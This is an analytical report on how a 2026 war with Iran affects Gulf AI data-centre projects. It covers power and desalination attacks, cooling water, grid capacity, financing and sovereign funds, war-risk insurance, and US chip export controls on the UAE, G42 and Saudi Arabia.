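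Kuwait's power stations took the most direct hits. An Iranian attack in early April caused significant damage at two plants that produce both electricity and fresh water, according to The National's *Kuwait Petroleum headquarters and power plants hit by drone attacks* (2026). Days later, around the start of the ceasefire, drones severely damaged three power stations and desalination plants, according to The New Arab's *Mapping the attacks on the Gulf since the US-Iran ceasefire*. Iran attacked such plants again in July.

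Soliman argues that the war did not change the Gulf's basic advantage in energy, but that attacks could if they disrupted power plants widely and for a long time. In May he wrote that this had not happened, and it still has not in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, where the largest AI projects are. Kuwait has come closest to such disruption, but has no comparable AI project.

Backup generators would not be enough in a long outage. A site drawing 1 GW would burn about 6 million litres of diesel a day, or roughly 200 tanker lorry loads. Data centres usually store enough fuel for a day or two, and after an attack on the grid they would compete for deliveries with hospitals and water plants.

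### Water for cooling

A cooling plant can release a data centre's heat outdoors by evaporating water in cooling towers, which saves electricity, or by blowing air over sealed coils, which saves water. The Gulf has little fresh water, and its summer air is often too hot for coils to work well without electric chillers. Evaporation is also less effective on the humid coast. These conditions help explain the region's high PUE.

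Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat. A site that cooled 1 GW of computers entirely this way would evaporate about 36 million litres a day, roughly what 70,000 people use at 500 litres each. At TAQA Distribution's industrial price of 7.84 dirhams per 1,000 litres, this would cost about $28 million a year. Recycled water, at 1.7 dirhams, would cost $6 million. Both sums are small beside an electricity bill of $1 billion, so operators have little financial reason to save water.

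Water supply is the greater worry. Most of the Gulf's drinking water comes from coastal desalination plants within range of Iranian weapons, and its big cities could not support their present populations without these plants, as KLKN-TV's *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant* explains. In a shortage, a government would almost certainly supply households before data centres. Recycled water offers only partial protection because it is treated sewage, so it depends on the same plants.

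Sealed liquid cooling largely avoids this risk because the same liquid circulates for years. Some of the newest AI systems can also run on coolant at 40°C or more, so coils can release the heat for much of the year with little help from chillers. A site built this way would need more electricity on the hottest afternoons but could keep running if the water supply failed.

### Finding power for the Abu Dhabi campus

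At full capacity, the UAE–US AI Campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE uses 173 TWh a year, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate cited in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a Chambers guide for lawyers. A campus drawing 5 GW all year would use 43.8 TWh, or 25% of that.

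This assumes that 5 GW covers the whole site. If it covers only the computers, the share would rise to 38% at a PUE of 1.5 and 46% at 1.8. Few data centres run at full load all year, which would lower the share. The emirate of Abu Dhabi has to supply the campus, and the share of its own generation is larger on any of these assumptions. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI, analytics power Abu Dhabi’s strategy for more efficient energy use*, reports that the emirate generates around 100 TWh a year, so 43.8 TWh would be an increase of more than two-fifths.

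Wood Mackenzie estimates that all the UAE's data centres used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025, and in March 2026 it forecast that they would use a little over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE, the first fifth of a larger campus, would alone use 8.76 TWh a year if its planned 1 GW ran continuously. The forecast therefore implies that Stargate UAE will not be fully in use by 2030. Hundt and colleagues warn that faster growth could require more gas turbines.

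Abu Dhabi has about 25 GW of generating capacity to meet its summer peak, but uses less than half of it on average. A data centre draws nearly the same power all year, so in winter it could use plants that would otherwise stand idle, but in August it would add to the peak. The Al Dhafra gas plant and Masdar's solar project together provide about 2 GW intended mainly for data centres. That would cover Stargate UAE, but up to 3 GW of the campus's demand would need other sources. *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (Rahman, 2026) reports an official projection that the emirate's capacity will reach 50 GW, which would be plenty for the campus if the new plants are built in time.

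In May 2025, before the war, the UAE's energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, was already calling data centres' demand for electricity "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", according to Argus' *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025). Gulf rules generally do not allow data-centre companies to bypass the state utilities by signing a contract with a private solar farm. The companies can buy from the grid or, in Abu Dhabi, apply for a licence to generate their own power on site.

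Saudi Arabia may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030 to supply its data centres, according to *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026). The kingdom aims to have 3 GW of data centres by then and 6.9 GW by 2034.

The grid may constrain data centres before generating capacity does. Christopher Gooding, an energy analyst writing in MEES before the war, argues that the main limit is often whether the grid can deliver enough electricity to one place. A large campus needs new substations and transmission lines, with enough spare equipment to keep running if one part fails. These can take years to plan and build. The Saudi Electricity Company invested 74 billion riyals (about $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, around 60% of it in the grid.

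Gooding suggests that governments should connect data centres only if they agree to use less power when the grid is under stress. Training suits this because engineers can pause it for a few hours. For inference, a company with data centres elsewhere could send some requests abroad. Owners will resist leaving expensive chips idle, but they could be asked to do so for only a few hours, mostly on summer afternoons and evenings. The same agreement would let a grid operator reduce demand by a gigawatt within minutes of a strike on a power station, before having to cut off homes.

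## State funds, outside investors and insurance

The cost of financing matters more to an AI data centre than the cost of electricity. At Soliman's estimate of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost $150–250 billion, most of it spent before customers paid anything. The Gulf's plans relied on foreign companies and lenders for part of the money, and the war hurt some of these sources much more than others.

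### Who pays for a data centre

Several kinds of investor usually share the cost of a data centre. A developer, such as Khazna or the London-based Pure Data Centre Group, puts up the building and installs the power and cooling equipment. It pays for part of this with its owners' money, which in the Gulf often comes from a sovereign wealth fund, and borrows the rest from banks or private credit funds. A hyperscaler or an AI company then rents the building, often for ten years or more, and usually brings its own chips, which can cost more than everything else on the site.

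Lenders care most about the tenant. A long lease signed by Microsoft is nearly as safe as a Microsoft bond, so a bank will lend much of the construction cost against it. Without a lease, the bank's security is a specialised building with few other uses, filled with cooling equipment. In early September, Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, warned that the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*).

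### Oil exports and government budgets

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut some Gulf countries' oil exports far more than others'. Alexander estimated in the spring that it blocked about a third of Saudi Arabia's crude exports and all of Kuwait's. Saudi Arabia can pump oil across the country to the Red Sea, and the UAE has a pipeline to its coast on the Gulf of Oman, but tankers from Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have to use the strait. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the combined loss of export capacity for Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Iraq at 6.7 million barrels a day.

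In March Alexander made rough forecasts of the Gulf states' 2026 budgets. The table compares them with the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecasts of each country's economic output, made after seven months of war. The percentages come from EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026), and the forecasts for the other countries come from Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026).

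| Country | Budget forecast for 2026, made in March | IMF forecast for output in 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Deficit of about 6% of GDP, little changed by the war | Recession |
| UAE | Possible surplus | Recession |
| Qatar | Sizeable deficit | Down 15.6% |
| Kuwait | Sizeable deficit | Down 16.7% |
| Bahrain | Sizeable deficit | Down 11.3% |
| Oman | No forecast | No contraction |

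*From war shock to comeback* (Salman, 2026) reports that the IMF expects the six Gulf economies together to shrink by 4.8% in 2026, having forecast 2% growth in April. *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock* (Sergie, 2026) compares the damage to that of the pandemic. The IMF also forecasts a 9.1% rebound in 2027, which would leave the Gulf economies nearly 4% larger than in 2025. But EconoTimes notes that this forecast assumes the strait will begin to reopen in March 2027 and be close to normal by October.

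Government revenue can hold up even while output falls. *Saudi Fiscal Deficit To Be Larger Than Budgeted in 2026*, an analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, calculates that Saudi oil output, adjusted for prices, will be about 17% lower this year. Yet the Saudi finance ministry expects total revenue to be 3.7% above budget, probably because each barrel has sold for more. High oil prices helped Kuwait far less in the months when it could export almost nothing.

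Saudi Arabia's deficit is growing because of spending, which the ministry expects to be 9.3% over budget. The ministry now forecasts a deficit of $65 billion (4.9% of GDP), up from $44 billion (3.3%) in the budget. Tim Callen, the economist who wrote the analysis, thinks 5.5% is more likely, which would still be slightly below the 6% that Alexander says was expected before the war. AGSI's *Putting Recent Saudi Budget Data Under the Microscope* reports newer figures that also point to a larger deficit than previously forecast. Government debt is only about 35% of GDP, so the kingdom can borrow more. Alexander's judgement that the war would have little net effect on the Saudi budget has held up so far.

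It depends, though, on the route to the Red Sea, which became more dangerous in the autumn. *New Attacks in Hormuz and Saudi Test Nerves* (Ghobari and Abdallah, 2026) reports an attack on a Saudi oil pipeline in September. Later that month, insuring a tanker from Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port cost three times what it had weeks earlier, according to *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026). In October Yemen's Houthis stepped up their missile strikes on the kingdom. Gulf Times reports that the IMF's regional director, Jihad Azour, nevertheless described the effect on the Saudi economy as limited.

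The UAE entered the war with the strongest public finances of the countries building AI data centres. Before the war, the IMF expected it to run surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years. The IMF now says that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have sizeable reserves and could afford to loosen their budgets for a time, according to Salman.

Kuwait and Qatar have lost a larger share of their income, but both have large sovereign wealth funds. Bahrain has much less to fall back on, and the rating agency Moody's has lowered its credit outlook. AGSI's *Bahrain's Familiar Economic Predicament* says the country is in economic trouble but has "a solid lifeboat", which probably means help from its richer neighbours, who promised it $10 billion in 2018.

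Governments also have new expenses, which Alexander lists as repairs, defence and perhaps pipelines or ports that avoid Hormuz. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe* describes the long, low-level conflict as a drain on Gulf budgets. Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026) reports that BMI, a research company, expects deficits across the Middle East and North Africa to average 6.2% of GDP in 2026 before narrowing the following year.

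### The sovereign wealth funds keep investing

Alexander argues that the wealthier states' reserves are far larger than any revenue they are likely to lose. Their funds can also keep investing the dividends and repayments they receive, even if governments stop adding money. This is convincing for the region as a whole, but Abu Dhabi, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar own nearly all of the $5 trillion. Much of the Saudi fund's money is in domestic companies and construction projects, which it could not sell quickly.

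MGX does not seem to have slowed its investment. Three weeks into the war it confirmed it would join a funding round for OpenAI, and in July it raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever, according to Fattah and colleagues. By Soliman's estimate, $49 billion would pay for 1 to 1.6 GW of computing. The fund is good evidence that Abu Dhabi can still raise money for AI, but weaker evidence about data centres in the Gulf, because much of MGX's money goes abroad.

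Gulf investors can also buy data centres that Iran cannot easily reach. In October 2025, MGX and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund were part of a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company valued at $40 billion. Alexander gives Aligned's capacity as 5 GW, the same as the planned Abu Dhabi campus. The low price per gigawatt suggests that the $40 billion excludes most of the tenants' chips and that some of the capacity is not yet built. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Gulf capital is still helping to build data centres in the United States, though on tighter terms.

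Saudi Arabia's Humain is a better test of whether outsiders will put money into the Gulf itself. In early September it was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres in the kingdom, according to Fattah and colleagues. If Humain could borrow $3 for every dollar it raised, it would have $10 billion, enough to build 200 to 330 MW of capacity, including chips. Raising the first $2.5 billion would show that some investors are willing, but Humain's plans for more than 6 GW would cost at least $180 billion.

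Qatar faces a harder choice because its economy has shrunk so much. Even so, Brookfield has confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with the Qatar Investment Authority will go ahead, CSIS reports. Yasir al-Rumayyan, the governor of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, said in March that data centres remained a priority. Governments have reason to sound confident during a war, so the money MGX and Brookfield have committed is stronger evidence than such statements.

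### Slower decisions by private developers

Pure Data Centre Group is the clearest case of an outside investor holding back. Its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, told CNBC in May that the company had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, told CNBC that decisions "are taking longer" because of the risks of being in the region. Delays can be expensive even without cancellations. If a developer has spent $5 billion on an unfinished site and pays 8% a year for the money, each year of delay costs it $400 million.

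Lawyers have also had to rewrite contracts. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reported in September that the war had not stopped investment, but that negotiators were closely examining force majeure clauses. These clauses excuse a company from obligations it cannot meet because of an event beyond its control.

A data centre contract signed during a war has to state which attacks, closures and delays count as force majeure, because a company may find it hard to argue later that the war was unforeseeable. Before 2026, developers, tenants and lenders could include war in a standard list of unlikely events. Suppose a developer promises to hand over a 100 MW building in January, but the transformers are on a ship whose owner will not send it into the Gulf. A force majeure clause could save the developer from paying damages for the delay. The tenant needs somewhere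 to put its chips, so it will want the right to leave after perhaps six months. The lender will want the tenant to stay, because the rent repays the loan.

By September investors were divided. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data-centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred. Some international investors were going ahead almost as before, while others preferred a "wait-and-see approach". One large private equity group was looking for data centres to buy now and sell later at higher prices. Tara Davies of the American investment firm KKR, which part-owns a Dubai data-centre company, told CNBC that "this is a game that lasts decades". Owners of existing sites have an interest in sounding confident, so the private equity group's search is better evidence of confidence, because it would be risking its own money on new purchases.

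### Diversion to Asia

Mayank Maheshwari, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks hyperscalers could divert projects from the Middle East to Asia, particularly South-East Asia, Japan and Australia. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* quotes both Maheshwari and Mark Whyte of Control Risks, a security consultancy, who sees "no slowdown in activity" in the Gulf and says volumes of work "are only up". A war would probably bring a security consultancy more work even if its clients were building less, so Whyte's observation is weak evidence about construction.

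There is no well-documented case of the war leading an investor to cancel a large Gulf AI project or move one to Asia. In the spring, Alexander knew of no announced cancellations of AI projects in the Gulf. In May, EnterpriseAM counted $46.1 billion of data-centre projects still moving forward in the UAE and $35.3 billion in Saudi Arabia. By Soliman's estimate, those sums would pay for 1.6 to 2.7 GW in total, so the count covers only a small part of what the two countries have announced.

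Hyperscalers have made some new commitments since then. Around the start of September, Amazon said it would make up to 50 MW available in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November. OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites but told Fattah and colleagues that it was making good progress in the UAE. Its British project stalled over electricity prices, so a retreat from a foreign site may be unrelated to Iran.

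The absence of cancellations does not rule out Maheshwari's prediction. A hyperscaler privately choosing between Abu Dhabi and Malaysia for its next site could pick Malaysia without cancelling anything or explaining why. Such diversions would appear only gradually, as the Gulf's share of new projects fell. Data centres also need customers, whose moves have been more visible. Many of those that left the damaged AWS regions now run their software in Europe or Asia.

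Large state-backed projects are the least likely to move. Tom's Hardware expects more trouble for marginal projects that depend on outside debt, cautious institutions or multinational customers with other options. This fits the evidence so far, since the known pause came from a private developer and the largest new fund came from a state-backed firm.

### How war-risk insurance works

An ordinary property policy covers fires, storms and accidents but excludes war. The usual exclusion applies to damage caused directly or indirectly by war, declared or not. The policy would therefore normally not pay for a fire started by a drone, or for damage from fragments that fell after an air-defence missile destroyed the drone.

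War can damage many sites at once, which is why AWS's availability zones failed together and why insurers exclude it. Fires usually break out independently, so premiums from thousands of undamaged buildings can pay for the one that burns. In a war, an insurer might have to pay for dozens of buildings damaged in the same week.

An owner who wants protection has to buy it separately, usually as political violence insurance, which can cover terrorism, sabotage, riots, civil war and war between states. Some owners buy only the terrorism cover because it is cheaper, so whether an attack in the Gulf counts as terrorism or war could decide who pays for the damage. A missile strike by the IRGC is an act of war. A drone attack by a militia in Iraq, the suspected source of the May attack on the Barakah nuclear plant, would be harder to classify. If the drones hit a data centre, its owner might claim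 under a terrorism policy, while the insurer might argue that the militia was fighting for Iran and that the attack was therefore an act of war.

Cover for lost income has similar gaps. Business interruption insurance normally pays only if the policy also covers the physical damage that caused the interruption. If a missile hit a substation and cut power to an undamaged data centre, the operator would probably receive nothing under an ordinary policy. A bank that lost its cloud service because of the strikes on AWS would face the same problem.

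Shipping gives the best public evidence of how premiums changed. Shipowners buy war cover separately. Insurers charge an extra percentage of the ship's value for each voyage through dangerous waters, and can raise the rate or cancel at a few days' notice. Premiums for Hormuz were still near record highs in late June, less than two weeks after the agreement meant to end the war, according to *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026). By then the United States had a $40 billion reinsurance facility, backed by Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, to share insurers' losses.

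Insurance contracts for buildings are private, and ship premiums are only a rough guide to what they cost, because a tanker is in danger for a few days and can turn back, while a data centre stays in place for decades. Iran has already named several data centres as targets. The Next Web expects insurance to make future Gulf data centres more expensive, and CSIS says that companies about to start building now have to consider what war-risk cover looks like for projects this large.

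The main difficulty is scale. Suppose an insurer believes a site worth $30 billion has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an attack that destroys a tenth of its value. The average loss would be $30 million a year, or 0.1% of the site's value. The insurer would charge more, perhaps several times more, because it may have misjudged the odds and because the same attack could hit other buildings it insures. A premium of 1% would come to $300 million a year, nearly twice what such a site saves on electricity by being in Abu Dhabi rather than at an average American location.

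The owner of a large enough data centre cannot buy full cover at any price. The entire American insurance facility for ships would pay for roughly one gigawatt of AI computing, and Abu Dhabi plans to put five gigawatts on one campus. An owner could insure only part of the value, for example the first $2 billion of damage, and carry the rest of the risk. A hyperscaler can cover that risk from its own profits, but a private developer usually cannot leave it uninsured because lenders require insurance for at least the amount of the loan.

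Governments can take on the risk instead. Israel, for example, pays for war damage to buildings from a state compensation fund. If a Gulf state offered the same to foreign tenants and lenders, it would remove much of the obstacle, but it might owe them billions while it was losing oil income.

### What two percentage points cost

Investors who see more risk also ask for a higher return. If a 1 GW project costs $30 billion and the war raises its cost of finance by two percentage points, the owner would pay an extra $600 million a year. At the regional average PUE, the site would use 15.8 TWh of electricity a year, so the extra cost would be the same as if the price of electricity rose by about 4 cents per kWh, or about 60% of Abu Dhabi's 6.3 cents.

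| Rise in the cost of finance | Extra cost per year on $30 billion | Equivalent rise in the electricity price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $150 million | 0.9 cents per kWh |
| 1 percentage point | $300 million | 1.9 cents per kWh |
| 2 percentage points | $600 million | 3.8 cents per kWh |
| 4 percentage points | $1.2 billion | 7.6 cents per kWh |

If the cost of finance rose by just over half a percentage point, the increase would cancel the $160 million a year that the site saves on electricity compared with an average American one. In Europe, electricity would cost about $2.4 billion a year more than in Abu Dhabi, even at the lower European price, so the cost of finance would have to rise by eight percentage points before the Gulf lost its advantage over Europe.

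These figures are at the high end because they assume the owner owes the full $30 billion all year. Chips lose their value quickly, so a lender would want its money back within a few years. If the owner repaid the $30 billion in five equal annual instalments, the average debt would be $18 billion, and two extra percentage points would cost $360 million a year, or about 2.3 cents per kWh.

Higher borrowing costs would hurt the Gulf's competitive position only if they rose more there than elsewhere. If the war raised interest rates by two percentage points everywhere, for example, Abu Dhabi would be at no new disadvantage to Virginia. Alexander points out that inflation and higher interest rates from the war could also make it harder to finance data centres in the United States, where the industry relies heavily on borrowing. The investment bank JP Morgan expects companies to issue $1.5 trillion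 of debt for AI over five years.

The Saudi government has not had trouble borrowing. Deloitte's *MEcon May 2026 edition* (2026) reports that by May the government had completed its 2026 borrowing plan and Moody's had reaffirmed its high credit rating. A private data centre with one tenant is a riskier borrower than a state, so its borrowing costs have probably risen by more, but lenders rarely publish the terms of such loans.

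A sovereign wealth fund can hide the increase by accepting a lower return than private investors would. If it accepted 6% where they wanted 8%, it would give up the same $600 million a year on a $30 billion project, in effect a state subsidy. For the full Abu Dhabi campus, the subsidy would be $3 billion a year at the low estimate of $150 billion. Before the war, the IMF forecast UAE surpluses averaging about $32 billion a year, so Abu Dhabi could probably afford it.

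## Chips, export licences and dependence on Washington

Abu Dhabi has the money to build data centres, but it needs American approval to fill them with the best AI chips, because Nvidia's chips fall under US export controls. Washington has loosened its rules for the Gulf since 2025, including during the war, and most of all for the UAE. In November 2026 it tightened them for data centres with Chinese customers, and President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad.

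### Why the chips need a licence

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. American export law still applies, because it covers many goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the export controls. It groups countries by perceived risk and rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. An exporter needs a licence to send highly rated chips to a country in a restricted group.

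All six Gulf states were in Country Group D:4, an American export-control category meant to limit the spread of missile technology. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls to that group, largely because it feared that Chinese companies would get chips in the Gulf that they could not buy at home. BIS can refuse a licence, delay it, or attach conditions about who may use the chips and what the owner must report. Operators replace AI chips every few years, so a Gulf data centre will need American permission again long after it opens.

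Buying from another supplier does not end the dependence on Washington. Nvidia's main competitor, AMD, is also American. China's Huawei makes AI chips, but they are less powerful, and in May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using them could breach American export rules.

### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42 had to choose between the United States and China before most of its neighbours did. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, still asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company denied links to China's government or military. Its investment fund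 sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, written shortly before the war, attributes G42's break with Chinese technology to American pressure. It says the Gulf states were still hedging between the United States and China. China's chips are less advanced, but Beijing does not regulate their export tightly, so buyers can get them sooner.

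Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent still have working infrastructure in the Gulf, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), which describes the region's turn towards American suppliers as fragile. It also suggests that cheap, open Chinese AI models could weaken a strategy based on controlling chips. This is only partly convincing because, although anyone can download an open model and run it without a Chinese partner, serving it to millions of people still takes many chips.

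Chinese companies in the Gulf cannot easily buy Nvidia's best chips for their own data centres. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

### The Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 agreements

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. About 18 close allies could have bought freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained cut off. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, would each have had a basic quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, although approved companies could have exceeded it. With their servers, that many H100s need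 roughly 70 MW, about a third of the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus's 200 MW first stage.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day. The decision removed the quotas, but the Gulf states still needed licences under the 2023 controls.

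Trump's agreement with the UAE that week tied chips to investment. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in its own country, and to bring its rules on sensitive technology closer to American ones. Reuters reported that a draft would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. A modern AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so a year's imports would use about 1 GW. Filling the 5 GW campus at that rate would take five years.

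The licences came slowly. Microsoft announced one for the UAE in early November 2025, but The American Bazaar noted that it did not include G42, Microsoft's main partner there. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not publish the requirements, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether the limit applied to each company or to both together.

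Even 35,000 chips each would have been a small start. 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW and are 6% of the 600,000 processors that CSIS says Nvidia could supply through its partnership with Humain. Humain would have needed many more licences to finish its plans.

### The July 2026 easing for the UAE

BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group otherwise made up mostly of close American allies, on 10 July 2026, two days after the April ceasefire collapsed. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, cites the UAE's investments in the United States and its "key role advancing U.S. interests" during Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran, among the reasons for the change.

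The UAE's new status does not allow unrestricted chip imports. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that BIS still requires a licence unless the final recipient and every user of the chips are on a list of approved recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced chips since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
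| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

Stargate UAE benefits from the list because OpenAI, Oracle and G42 are all on it. A company that only buys the chips or handles them in transit does not need to be on it. Khazna, which builds the data halls, could therefore buy chips for OpenAI without a licence, but would need one to use them itself.

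G42's position is less secure. Its nine-month exemption and Core42's expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then, the two must "become U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define the phrase, which could mean moving their headquarters to the United States or giving American owners control. Either would be odd for a company that Abu Dhabi created to build up its own AI industry. BIS promises a decision within 30 days of an application.

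Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman did not get the same treatment. Humain still has to apply for export licences, although the Commerce Department has said it will keep supporting exports to Saudi Arabia.

### Leakage to China and the Trump family's businesses

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the May 2025 agreements. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said it was unclear how the Gulf states would keep the chips from China, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who had succeeded Gallagher, called for safeguards. The July 2026 rule revived the argument. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech Transfers* (2026) criticised BIS for giving G42 licence-free access despite allegations that the company had passed technology to China. It also reported that the bureau's chief considered enforcement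 understaffed.

In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded to fears of smuggling by pointing out that AI servers fill cabinets weighing about two tonnes, so an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. That is a reasonable answer to theft from a large site run by a known company. But counting cabinets would not show who was using them over the internet, and until November 2026 American export rules did not generally prevent Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

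The objections about money mainly concern World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family part-owns. In May 2025 the company announced that MGX would use its digital dollar, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the reserves behind USD1, so it stood to gain from such a large payment. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the deal corruption and said the administration should reverse its decision to sell AI chips to the UAE.

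World Liberty denied any connection with the chip decisions and said Trump had no part in the sale. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House has said that his children manage his assets and that he has no conflict of interest.

The dates are consistent with a favour in return for money, but no public document shows such an exchange. The administration also had policy reasons for the approvals, since it wanted American technology used around the world and the UAE was offering large investments in the United States. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which is not known to have invested in World Liberty, received its first licence on the same terms as G42. Even if there was no bargain, the president had a conflict of interest, because his family was in business with the man whose companies needed his administration's approval.

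### Chinese customers and the rule of 19 November

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could therefore use them in someone else's data centre. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule on remote access as a way to stop companies getting round the restrictions on physical shipments.

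The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to GPUs affects Gulf operators. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. About 760 H100s, rated at roughly 15,800 each, would reach it, as would a few hundred Blackwell chips. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could hold up to 100,000 modern chips, so renting out less than 1% of them to Chinese companies could be enough to require a licence. Operators cannot avoid this by dividing the work among linked sites, because BIS adds those together.

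The July exemption does not protect G42 or the American companies on the UAE list from the new restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the restriction in part 744 of the export regulations, which governs who uses goods and how, and under the Federal Register text, approval does not override that part's controls. A Gulf data centre that already supplied significant computing to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chips. Its government has a reason to enforce the restriction, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export system. The UAE has only just gained its higher status.

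Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, are exempt. ByteDance might therefore still run TikTok's recommendations on rented chips in the Gulf, but it would need a licence to train a large language model there.

The rule should have little effect on the biggest projects, since their planned tenants are American. But if Western companies decided that the Gulf was too dangerous, Chinese AI developers short of chips would be obvious replacements, and the rule now lets Washington veto them.

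The same rule could also help the Gulf slightly against its competitors. It requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and analysts had named South-East Asia as a place hyperscalers might build instead. But American companies are exempt in these countries if their suppliers report the shipments, so the rule gives Amazon and Microsoft little reason to change their plans.

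### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November, a day after the rule took effect, Trump told reporters that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump said he would not allow a planned site in Finland and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials about the idea. He did not say how the tax would work, when it would begin or which companies would pay it.

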